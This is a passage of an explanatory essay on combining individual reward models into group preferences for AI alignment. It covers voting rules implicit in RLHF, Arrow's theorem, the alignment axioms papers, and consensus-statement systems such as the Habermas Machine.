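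Dialogue also has an advantage when someone's criterion is missing from the training population. Suppose nobody in the training data shared Ruth's rule about returned visits, and two trajectories differ only in whether the neighbour had visited first. Both basis functions would score the two trajectories equally, so whatever Ruth's weights were, the model would predict a 50% chance of her choosing either one, even after she had made a thousand such choices. In a conversation, she could explain the rule in one sentence. A criterion that only a few people use could be lost in the same way, since a small set of basis functions fits the data best by covering the differences that affect the most choices. LoRe also can't represent someone who dislikes what a basis function rewards, because it forbids negative weights, which Freedman allows.

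The studies of LoRe, PReF and P-TTT don't include a reflective dialogue, and the networks that Blair and colleagues compared with IRDA had no low-rank structure. PReF's developers did make one related comparison, using descriptions that PRISM participants had written of how they wanted a chatbot to behave. Answers generated from these descriptions beat unpersonalised answers 61.9% of the time, while PReF's answers beat them 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. But a language model judged which answers won, and the participants wrote their descriptions without being asked questions. Li and colleagues found that people leave a lot out when they describe their preferences this way.

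Handa and colleagues' experiment on news articles came closer, but whether open questions or comparisons did better depended on which system made the predictions. A fair test of IRDA against LoRe would give each method the kind of answer it uses, collected from the same people, and would include some cases where the judgment depends on unusual criteria like Ruth's.

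## Can individual reward models be combined into one that represents a group?

Engineers can combine individual reward models into one for a group, but someone has to choose the aggregation rule. Different rules can favour different behaviour, even when every individual model is accurate. Ordinary RLHF also uses an aggregation rule, though the engineers may not have chosen it deliberately.

### The voting rule inside ordinary RLHF

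Suppose 100 people have to settle how the blue agent on the farm should behave, and they are considering three plans:

- **A:** the agent never leaves its own orchard.
- **B:** it enters other orchards only to clear garbage.
- **C:** it goes wherever it likes and clears any garbage it comes across.

Fifty-five people care most about boundaries and rank the plans A, B, C. The other 45 care most about garbage and rank them B, C, A. In head-to-head votes, A beats both B and C by 55 to 45.

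If engineers pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward model, B gets the highest reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry fit to pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count. This is an old voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option:

- A scores 55 × 2 + 45 × 0 = 110.
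- B scores 55 × 1 + 45 × 2 = 145.
- C scores 55 × 0 + 45 × 1 = 45.

This happens because the fit makes each option's predicted number of wins match its actual number. Predicted wins rise with reward, so an option with more wins overall must get a higher reward. Here the best-fitting rewards for A, B and C are about 0.99, 1.52 and 0. With these rewards, A has only a 37% predicted chance of beating B, although 55% of people prefer A.

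The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can give each option any value. It also adds a small penalty on large rewards so there is always a single best fit. Real training meets these conditions only roughly, and the differences can change the winner. For example, if nearly all the comparisons were between A and B, A would get the higher reward.

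Borda's choice of B is defensible because everyone ranks B first or second. But the rule is easy to manipulate. If 36 of the 55 pretended to prefer C to B, B's score would fall to 109 and A would win with 110. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators may have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the rule can neglect people with a lot at stake. In their example, a chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. RLHF would therefore teach the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly and hurts low-income students badly. They prove that no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can always rank options by their average benefit, even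 with unlimited comparisons.

### Rewards have no common scale

Personal reward models seem to offer a solution, because they represent how strong each person's preferences are. Suppose the models of the 55 people give A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and the models of the 45 people give them 0, 1 and 0.5. The mean rewards are 0.55 for A, 0.89 for B and 0.225 for C, so B wins.

Multiplying the rewards of the 55 people by ten, to 10, 8 and 0, changes nobody's ranking, but the means become 5.5 for A and 4.85 for B, so A wins.

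Under the Bradley-Terry model, the larger numbers mean that the 55 people choose more consistently, not necessarily that they care ten times as much. Each of them would pick A over B 55% of the time with the original rewards and 88% of the time with the larger ones. People may be consistent because they care deeply, or because they use a simple test, such as whether the agent stayed at home. Averaging fitted rewards could therefore give extra influence to people whose criteria are easy to apply.

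A common remedy is to rescale each person's rewards to run from 0 to 1. This gives everyone the same range, including people who barely care about the result. It also makes the outcome depend on which options are on the list. Suppose someone adds a plan to steal apples, which the 55 hate, and their models give it −9. After rescaling, their rewards for A and B are 1 and 0.98, so their preference for A over B has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.02.

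### The mean, the minimum and the Nash product

Instead of taking the mean, a group could choose the plan whose lowest individual reward is highest. It could also use the Nash product, from John Nash's work on bargaining, which multiplies everyone's rewards together. One very low reward sharply reduces the product, but unlike the minimum, the product also depends on everyone else's rewards.

This table shows the scores of A and B under each rule, with the winner in brackets. C never wins. For the Nash product, the table gives the 100th root to keep the numbers readable.

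| Rule | Original rewards | Rewards of the 55 multiplied by 10 | 10 added to rewards of the 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | A 0.55, B 0.89 (B) | A 5.5, B 4.85 (A) | A 5.05, B 5.39 (B) |
| Minimum | A 0, B 0.8 (B) | A 0, B 1 (B) | A 1, B 0.8 (A) |
| Nash product | A 0, B 0.88 (B) | A 0, B 3.14 (B) | A 2.82, B 2.60 (A) |

All three rules choose B with the original rewards. Multiplying one group's rewards by a positive number can change which plan the mean chooses, but not which plan the Nash product chooses, because every plan's product is multiplied by the same factor. Adding a constant to one group's rewards can change the choice under the Nash product or the minimum, but not under the mean, because every plan's mean changes by the same amount. Comparisons can't show whether such a constant should be added, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between rewards.

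Averaging people's rewards requires a unit that means the same for everyone. The Nash product requires a meaningful zero, such as what each person would get if the group failed to agree. Using the minimum requires both a common unit and a meaningful zero.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trained language models with the minimum rule, applied to groups of people instead of individuals. To find the groups, its algorithm starts with several reward models, then alternates between assigning each person to the model that best predicts their choices and refitting each model to the people assigned to it. At each step of training the language model, it then identifies the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the language model to raise that reward.

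In a test with GPT-2 writing film reviews, 80% of the preference data favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This case is convenient because one review can satisfy both preferences, whereas the blue agent can't both stay at home and clear garbage next door.

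Chakraborty and colleagues also tested a model with 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4 playing the users. In one test, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority's preferences fell from 70% when the groups were equal in size to 42% when the majority was ten times larger. A language model trained on that lopsided data beat the untrained model 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. With MaxMin-RLHF, the win rates were 57.5% and 60%. Even with equal groups, the single reward model produced win rates of only 56% and 52%.

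These results come from small models and simulated users, so they are early evidence at best. The algorithm also compares the groups' rewards directly, so if one group's reward model gave low scores to everything, training would favour that group even if the language model already served it well. The risk is greater if each "group" is one person, because a single faulty personal model could decide the result.

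### Counting yes-or-no verdicts

A reward model that returns only 1 or 0, as IRDA's does, avoids part of the scale problem because no person's model can add more than 1 to an option's total. Adding up these outputs works like approval voting, where people approve as many options as they like and the option with the most approvals wins.

The rating at which people approve of a plan can still change the winner. If everyone approves of plans they rate at 0.5 or higher, A gets 55 approvals, B gets 100 and C gets 45, so B wins. If they approve only of plans they rate at 0.9 or higher, A gets 55, B gets 45 and C gets none, so A wins even though the preferences are the same.

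Errors in the models distort the count as well. In the farming study, IRDA's models were right about 68% of the time. Suppose every model in a group has this accuracy, its errors are independent of the others', and it is equally likely to miss an approval or a disapproval. If a share $t$ of the group truly approves of some behaviour, the expected share of approving models is

$$0.68t + 0.32(1 - t) = 0.32 + 0.36t$$

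True approval of 90% therefore appears as about 64%. Even unanimous approval appears as only 68%, so a group that required a 70% majority would expect to fall short at any level of true approval.

A simple majority rule works better in a large group, since 64% is still a majority. Chance matters more in a small group. If nine out of ten people approve, there is about a 26% probability that no more than five of the ten models will predict approval.

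If the error rates were known, the group could correct for them by inverting the formula. But the 68% figure is a balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on approvals and disapprovals, so the separate error rates can't be calculated from it. The models could, for example, recognise 90% of approvals but only 46% of disapprovals. Behaviour that only 30% of the group approves of would then appear to have majority approval, at 65%.

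The reward models' errors probably aren't independent either. If they all run on the same language model, and it fails to detect that the agent took an apple, the reward models of everyone who objects to theft will tend to make the same mistake. Adding more people doesn't cancel out these mistakes. Groups that rely on such tallies could check them by asking some members directly about a sample of cases.

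### Combining definitions or combining verdicts

So far, each model has evaluated the behaviour and the group has combined the results. A group could instead combine its members' value definitions into one shared definition and use that to judge behaviour. This is appealing because people can read and debate a definition. But a definition made by majority vote can allow behaviour that every member rejects.

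Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each think respect requires only one thing. Ana thinks the agent must stay in its own orchard, Ben thinks it must pick up its own garbage, and Cleo thinks it must not block its neighbours. An agent then wanders through other orchards, leaves its garbage lying around and blocks its neighbours.

| | Must it stay home? | Must it clear its garbage? | Must it avoid blocking? | Was this agent respectful? |
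|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | No | No | No | No |

No requirement has more than one vote, so the majority definition of respect contains no requirements. That definition would accept this agent, although all three people reject it. Each person's row is consistent, but the majority's row is not, because an agent can't be disrespectful if respect requires nothing of it.

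This is a problem of judgement aggregation, the study of how groups combine yes-or-no judgements that are logically connected. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When some propositions are logically connected in certain ways, no procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements while treating all people alike, treating all propositions alike, and accepting any consistent set of individual judgements.

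A group can avoid the contradiction by voting only on verdicts. In this example, the agent would pass if it met any two of the three requirements, since two people would then approve. This rule is sensible, but nobody in the group holds it, and the group would have to infer it from the votes. In a real group with a dozen criteria and personal exceptions, the pattern in the votes may be too complicated to state. The group would also have to run every member's model on each new case.

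The group could combine everyone's requirements into one shared definition. An agent that met it would satisfy all three people, but each person could add requirements that the others consider pointless. A better compromise might be to write a shared definition and test it against the members' individual verdicts. The definition would fail if it accepted even one agent that everyone rejected.

### What Arrow's theorem forbids

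The best-known limit on combining preferences is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It concerns rules that turn individual rankings into a collective ranking. Arrow proved that with at least two people and three options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings and always produces a consistent collective ranking.
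- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's preferences always decide the result.

The Borda count fails the third condition. If the group drops plan C, A beats B by 55 points to 45, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. A majority vote on each pair meets the third condition but can fail the first. If three people rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No reward function can reproduce these results, because A's reward would have to be higher than itself.

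Arrow's theorem means that a group using rankings has to give up at least one of the conditions, and many people would give up the third condition first. The theorem doesn't show that representative reward models are impossible or that every rule is equally bad.

The theorem also doesn't cover every kind of input. If people's rewards had a common scale, the mean would satisfy versions of all four conditions. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains if each person's strength of preference is measured but can't be compared with anyone else's. Approval tallies, which count yes-or-no verdicts, also avoid the impossibility. Each plan gets a separate verdict, so removing C doesn't affect the counts for A and B, but someone who approves of both A and B can't register a preference between them.

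The first condition is demanding too, because real disagreements often have some structure. Suppose people disagree only about how far the agent may go into a neighbour's orchard, and everyone likes a plan less the further it departs from their preferred distance. With an odd number of voters, pairwise majority votes then never form a cycle.

### When a reward model overrules everyone

Arrow's second condition, that the result should respect unanimous preferences, looks like the easiest to meet. Ordinary reward models can fail it. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied two basic requirements, or axioms, for a collective reward model:

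- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one option to another, it gets the higher reward.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the majority's preferences on every pair fit together into one ranking, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, it does.

The plans for the blue agent show that the Borda count fails the majority requirement, since the majority's preferences form the ranking A, B, C, but Borda puts B first. Borda does meet the requirement to respect unanimous preferences, but RLHF can fail even that, because real reward models calculate rewards from features of the options and so can't give each option whatever value fits best. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest case, where the reward is a weighted sum of the features. They proved that fitting such a model with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with a wide range of similar losses, can violate both requirements.

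The following example adapts their proof. Sixty people like the agent to clear garbage anywhere. Another 40 want it to clear as little as possible next door, because it has to trespass to do so, and they don't mind what it does at home. Engineers fit a reward model to everyone's comparisons of trajectories P, Q and R, then use it to score S:

| Trajectory | Cleared next door | Cleared at home | Score for each of the 60 | Score for each of the 40 | Fitted reward |
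|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 kg | 1 kg | 4 | −3 | 0.81 |
| Q | 2 kg | 1 kg | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| R | 1 kg | 0 kg | 1 | −1 | 0.270 |
| S | 0.99 kg | 0.02 kg | 1.01 | −0.99 | 0.267 |

Every comparison among P, Q and R splits 60 to 40, so the best-fitting model spaces their rewards evenly. P, Q and R are also evenly spaced in the amount of garbage cleared next door, so the model gives a reward of 0.27 for each kilogram cleared next door and nothing for garbage cleared at home. All 100 people slightly prefer S to R, but the model gives S the lower reward.

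Adding S to the training data doesn't necessarily help. S and R are so similar that ranking them wrongly barely increases the training loss, whereas changing the weights would worsen the model's fit to the larger disputes. In Ge and colleagues' counterexample, the training data includes the unanimous comparison, and the fitted model still gets it wrong. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out that the published proof contains an incorrect value, but that correcting it doesn't change the result.

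Personal reward models have a clear advantage here, because averaging their rewards preserves unanimous preferences as long as the individual models get them right. If every person's model gives S a higher reward than R, the mean does too, whatever scale each person's rewards are on. In the example, the mean is 0.21 for S and 0.20 for R. When people disagree, the average may still go against the majority.

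Ge and colleagues designed an alternative rule for building one model from pooled rankings. It fills the collective ranking from the top. For each place, it considers only the options that a weighted sum of features could put there without overruling a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most other options in majority votes. The rule satisfies both requirements, but Ge and colleagues present it as theory and don't claim that it outperforms RLHF in practice.

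A more flexible reward model may not be enough. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network. They treat the principles in an AI's constitution as the voters, so a failure means that an answer could be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward. They also show that weighted sums satisfy Pareto optimality in an idealised case, where the differences between compared answers are all the same size and cover every direction equally, but the majority requirement can fail even then.

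Nasipuri and colleagues instead penalize a reward model during fitting for overruling unanimous or majority preferences. On a real dataset that recorded each annotator's labels, their weighted-sum reward model produced 16% fewer violations than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. This modest gain suggests that engineers can reduce the problem without personal models.

### How much average benefit pooling can lose

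A rule could satisfy these axioms and still leave people worse off on average than they need to be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss with a ratio called distortion:

$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility the method achieves}}$$

Distortion measures how a method does in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 would mean the method always does as well as possible, and a distortion of 2 that it sometimes achieves only half of the possible benefit. Each person's utility for an option lies between 0 and 1, and people choose between options according to a Bradley-Terry formula in which $\beta$ multiplies the difference in utility. The larger $\beta$ is, the more consistently people choose the option they prefer.

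If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D = \frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many options. RLHF's guarantee is worse than $D$ when there are at least three options, but its distortion is never more than $D^2$, provided that training can move the AI as far as it likes from its original behaviour:

| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee, $D$ | Upper limit for RLHF, $D^2$ |
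|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More consistent choices make the guarantee worse because they reveal less about how strongly a person prefers one option to another. When $\beta$ is large, a person almost always picks the option they prefer, whether they prefer it by a fair amount or by a great deal.

Gölz and colleagues prove the lower limit with a population in which a small minority has a lot at stake. Suppose $\beta = 5$ and about 2.5% of people value option A at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other option at 0.01. The minority almost always chooses A, and the majority leans very slightly against it, so A wins half of its comparisons, like every other option. The comparison data therefore don't distinguish A from the other options, even though its average utility is about 0.025, compared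 with 0.010 for the others.

Nash learning from human feedback, which is unrelated to the Nash product despite the name, achieves the best possible guarantee on distortion. It looks for a random mix of outputs that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. RLHF training usually keeps the AI close to its original behaviour. With that restriction, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$, and it can be unlimited for some choices of which pairs people compare. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee in all these cases.

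Nash learning still isn't better in every case. With the rankings of the 55 and the 45, it would choose plan A, which beats each rival in a straight vote. But if the two groups' original rewards measured real benefits on a common scale, plan B's average benefit would be about 1.6 times plan A's.

With enough repeated comparisons from each person, engineers could in theory avoid distortion altogether by working out everyone's utilities up to a constant and choosing the option with the highest average utility. This supports using personal reward models, but it assumes that the same $\beta$ applies to everyone. That assumption puts everyone's utilities on a common scale, which real data don't provide.

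### Keeping several reward functions

Engineers can also represent a group with several reward functions instead of one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a small set of reward functions, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of options, the weighted share of functions that favour one option matches the share of people who prefer it.

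Two functions are enough to reproduce every vote on the blue agent's plans exactly. One ranks the plans A, B, C and has a weight of 0.55, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has a weight of 0.45. A single function that ranked the plans A, B, C would represent the 55% majorities for A as unanimous.

A collection of every person's true reward function, weighted equally, would also be perfectly calibrated, but Halpern and colleagues consider this impractical for a large population. They prove that a much smaller set can come close, and that its size depends on the acceptable error, not on the number of people. They also show that engineers can remove functions that disagree unusually often with the population without losing much accuracy.

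The training method doesn't require data on who made each choice, only on how the votes split. It fits one reward model, measures how far that model's predictions are from the votes, fits another to the remaining error, and so on. On four datasets, one of which came from simulated people, combinations of two to four models often matched the vote shares better than any single yes-or-no predictor could, even one that always predicted the majority choice. The gains tapered off at around six models.

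A set of reward functions can match a group's votes without matching the real people in it. Suppose half of a group prefers A to B, and half prefers C to D. The people who prefer A might all prefer C, or they might all prefer D. The vote shares are the same in both cases, so a set that matches them could combine opinions in a way that nobody does. Personal models record which opinions each person holds together.

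Halpern and colleagues suggest several ways to use a calibrated set of reward functions. A chatbot could show answers that reflect different views, merge them into a consensus statement, use the function that best fits the current user, or pick a function at random according to the weights. They note that a neutral answer or a refusal may be better on highly contested subjects.

These options suit a chatbot better than a shared agent, because a chatbot can answer different people differently, while the blue agent can follow only one plan at a time. If it picked a reward function at random each day, it would follow plan A on 55% of days and plan B on 45%. Some groups might accept this as a fair way of taking turns. Others would rather have plan B every day, since nobody ranks it last, and they would need an aggregation rule to choose it.

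## What happened when systems pooled people's stated values?

In studies where researchers asked participants, most thought the collective result was fair. The newest systems define fairness more precisely, but their developers have mainly tested them with language models or simulated voters instead of asking people.

### Models that vote on food donations

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, sends surplus food from shops and other donors to food pantries, shelters and other organisations. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, sometimes making more than 100 decisions a day each, and often picked whichever was convenient. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping the people involved design an algorithm to recommend recipients.

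The main question was how to balance an organisation's need for food against its distance from the donor. Many donors are in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers some driving but favours places that need the food less.

The twenty-three participants were the staff who oversaw the matching, volunteer drivers, and people from donor and recipient organisations. All but one were white, and eight left after the first session or two. The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues reasoned that these clients rarely know how the service works, and the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests.

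Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, local poverty and the time since they last received a donation. The system used these choices to estimate a weight for each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, try it on new comparisons, and then choose whether that rule or the fitted model represented them better. This back-and-forth was meant to help people settle on a consistent policy, which is also an aim of reflective dialogue.

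For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. Lee and colleagues chose this rule partly because theory suggests it works well when rankings are noisy estimates of what people want. A dispatcher sees the top recommendations, along with the average rank each stakeholder group gave them, and makes the final decision.

Participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs and considered the collective algorithm fair. When tested on records of past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. The voting may not explain this improvement, because the dispatchers had often prioritized convenience, and almost any rule that gave weight to need might have done better.

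### Asking which value is wiser

WeBuildAI needs a list of factors before anyone can build a model. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) start from people's own words instead in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They noticed that people mean different things by "honesty", as Blair and colleagues found with "respect". One person who values honesty may pay attention to the strength of the evidence, another to how the listener could misunderstand them, and a third to whether they are speaking from the heart.

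Their method, moral graph elicitation, works as follows:

1. A participant considers a message that someone might send to a chatbot, such as a parent asking how to handle disobedient children.
2. An interviewing chatbot asks what matters in answering it. If the participant replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks about choices they have made themselves and what they paid attention to.
3. The chatbot sets aside criteria that are merely practical. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs it to be open, but only their wish for an intimate setting counts as a value.
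4. The remaining criteria go on a "values card", with a title and a short summary.
5. Participants look at pairs of cards and judge which value is wiser for that situation.

They define one value as wiser than another if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The first value might clarify what was important about the second, or balance it against something else. Each judgement adds an arrow to a graph, from one card to a wiser one in a particular context. A chatbot could then answer a similar message using the values the arrows lead to.

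Klingefjord and colleagues rejected an ordinary vote on values because people's values depend on their circumstances. People also learn, so an average would discard what the most experienced participants know. In their trial, values held by women who had sought advice about abortion often rose to the top of the graph, although nobody had designated the women as experts.

The trial used three deliberately divisive messages and a representative sample of 500 Americans. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought the final graph was fair even if other participants hadn't judged their value the wisest.

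These figures are high for a subject like abortion, and the format of the cards may partly explain them. One card might call for encouraging a woman to make her own choice, and another for helping her find people with more life experience to talk to. Supporters and opponents of abortion could accept both cards and still disagree about what the chatbot should tell her. Klingefjord and colleagues also left training a model on the graph for future work, so participants approved a set of values without seeing how a chatbot would apply them.

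The graph doesn't remove the need for an aggregation rule either. If 60 people judge one card wiser and 40 judge the other wiser, someone has to decide whether that is enough to draw an arrow between them. Majority judgements could also form a cycle, with card A judged wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A. Klingefjord and colleagues believe that knowing the context and how values relate to one another could help overcome some impasses in social choice theory, but they don't work this out in full.

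### Public input at AI companies

AI companies have run larger but simpler exercises. In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write the principles for a chatbot, an approach it called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants submitted statements on the online platform Polis and voted on each other's. The process favoured statements supported by groups that tended to disagree with each other, rather than those with the most votes overall.

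Klingefjord and colleagues argue that pooling stated values this way produced agreement on comments whose meaning was unclear, such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". They were promoting a rival method, but their objection seems right. Two people can both vote for doing the right thing while disagreeing about what that is in nearly every case, and their votes won't show the disagreement.

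In August 2025, OpenAI reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes the behaviour it wants. OpenAI found broad agreement and changed parts of the document where people's views differed from it. The company decided which changes to accept, so participants advised it but had no vote.

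### Predicting how people would rank a statement

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that produces a statement a group can endorse. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, and a language model drafts several group statements. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how they would rank the drafts, so it acts as a personal reward model. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a draft. The members then criticise that draft, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a new one.

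More than 5,700 people took part in the research, which included a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the UK population. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. They judged the system's final output, which participants in the moral graph trial did not do.

Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that the voting happens only after the language model has written the drafts, so it can only choose among them. If every draft leaves out someone's main concern, even a perfectly fair vote won't restore it.

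### Building a statement token by token

Blair and Larson's solution is to apply a fairness rule while the statement is being written. They represent each person with a language model prompted with that person's opinion. Given the text so far, this model assigns a probability to each possible next token. A more probable continuation is supposed to fit the person's view better.

Their worked example has two people and the question "What is the future of energy?" One person's opinion is "Go solar" and the other's is "Go nuclear". The statement begins "We should", and each step is a whole phrase instead of a token. The first number is the solar supporter's and the second is the nuclear supporter's:

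```
We should...
|-- invest in clean energy         0.7 / 0.7
|     |-- with a diverse portfolio   0.8 / 0.9
|     |-- prioritizing solar         0.7 / 0.2
|-- go nuclear                     0.2 / 0.6
|-- wait and see                   0.1 / 0.1
```

(Some of these add up to more than 1, so they can't be real probabilities, but they show how the method works.)

A person's utility for a complete statement is the product of the numbers along its path. For "invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio", the solar supporter's utility is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The four possible statements come out as follows:

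| Statement | Solar supporter | Nuclear supporter | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean energy, diverse portfolio | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Clean energy, prioritizing solar | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the group wants a single statement, Blair and Larson choose the one that leaves the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible. In this case, that is the diverse portfolio.

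They also consider lotteries, in which the system picks a statement at random with chosen probabilities. Let $p(X)$ be the probability of statement $X$ and $U_i(X)$ be person $i$'s utility for it. The best lottery is the one that maximises the Nash product of everyone's expected utility:

$$\prod_i \sum_X p(X)\, U_i(X)$$

In the example, the diverse portfolio is both people's favourite, so it gets all the probability. If the language model had never proposed "with a diverse portfolio", the result would be a real lottery. The Nash product would be largest when the system picked the solar statement about 31% of the time and "go nuclear" about 69%. The solar supporter's expected utility would then be 0.29 and the nuclear supporter's 0.46.

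A lottery that maximises the Nash product is always in the core, which means that no group has grounds to break away. A group that breaks away controls a share of the probability equal to its share of the population. For a group $S$ out of $n$ people to object to a lottery $p$, there must be another lottery $p'$ with

$$\frac{|S|}{n}\, U_i(p') \ge U_i(p)$$

for everyone in $S$, and at least one of them must do strictly better.

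Acting alone, the solar supporter controls half the probability and could get a utility of 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.245. If the system always chose "go nuclear", which has the highest total utility of the remaining statements, they would get only 0.20 and could object. The lottery gives them 0.29, so they can't. The nuclear supporter could get 0.30 alone and gets 0.46 from the lottery, so they can't object either.

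Blair and Larson checked this on small artificial trees with 81 possible statements each. No group could improve on the Nash lottery, however polarised the simulated people were. When the system always picked the statement with the highest total utility, breakaway groups could gain more as polarisation increased, and the gains became very large.

To write with the lottery, the system chooses each phrase in proportion to the probability of the statements it leads to. In the reduced example, it would follow "We should" with "invest in clean energy" 31% of the time.

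Someone must first list every possible statement, which is difficult because 50 tokens with two options each give about a quadrillion statements. Blair and Larson suggest shortening the list by grouping tokens into longer chunks, but they prove that this can make the best available lottery worse by any factor. In the reduced example, losing the diverse portfolio cuts the Nash product from 0.35 to 0.13, but the new lottery is still in the core because the core is defined only over the listed statements.

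This weakens their objection to the Habermas Machine. A language model also proposes the tokens in their own system, so it still controls which statements are possible. Because it works in smaller steps, it is less likely to exclude a good compromise, but the fairness guarantee doesn't cover the compromises it does exclude.

### Results against the Habermas Machine

For real opinions, Blair and Larson searched for one good statement instead of calculating a lottery. They tried two methods:

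- **Beam search** keeps the four most promising partial statements. It extends each one by a token in several ways, scores the results by the person they suit least, and keeps the best four.
- **Finite lookahead** examines every continuation up to four tokens long, with two options at each step, and adds the first token of the best one. This should reduce hedging, because the system can accept a controversial phrase if a qualification soon follows.

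Neither method comes with a guarantee of fairness.

They measured each statement by egalitarian perplexity. If $\bar{L}_i$ is the average logarithm of the probabilities that person $i$'s model gives to the tokens of the statement, then

$$\text{EPPL} = \max_i\, e^{-\bar{L}_i}$$

A score of 4 means that the typical token had a probability of about one in four for the person whom the statement suits least. Lower scores are better.

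The test used three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, such as whether we are living in a golden age of democracy, and the opinions people had written in response. Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, represented the people and wrote the new statements. Beam search averaged 2.87 and finite lookahead averaged 4.18. Choosing the best of four ordinary drafts scored 6.35. A version of the Habermas Machine that ran on Llama scored 9.67, and the Habermas Machine's original statements scored 15.69.

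Beam search had a large advantage in this test because it used the same model to search for statements that score well on nearly the same measure. The original statements also came from a different language model, which Blair and Larson mention as a possible reason those statements scored poorly.

An appendix to the 2025 preprint of *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* describes a harder test. Another small model, Gemma 2 9B, wrote statements on five questions. Blair and Larson measured perplexity with both Gemma and Llama, and asked GPT-4.1 to rank the six methods' statements on behalf of each person. The last column gives the average rank from the least satisfied person, where 6 is the worst possible:

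| Method | Perplexity (Gemma) | Perplexity (Llama) | Worst rank (GPT-4.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best of 10 drafts | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Best of 5 drafts | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Habermas Machine (5 drafts) | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |
| Finite lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |

Writing 50 drafts and keeping the best one beat both beam search and finite lookahead on every measure. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, beam search was only slightly ahead of the Habermas Machine, and finite lookahead came last. The large gap in the first test therefore seems to depend mostly on the choice of measure.

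These probabilities may also not represent people well. Blair and Larson checked them against 42 people who had written their opinions on abortion and rated five statements. The probabilities correlated with the ratings, but Blair and Larson call the correlation "somewhat low" even when the model saw a person's whole opinion. The correlation was lower still when the model saw only part of the opinion, which suggests that a fuller account of each person's views, perhaps from a dialogue, would help.

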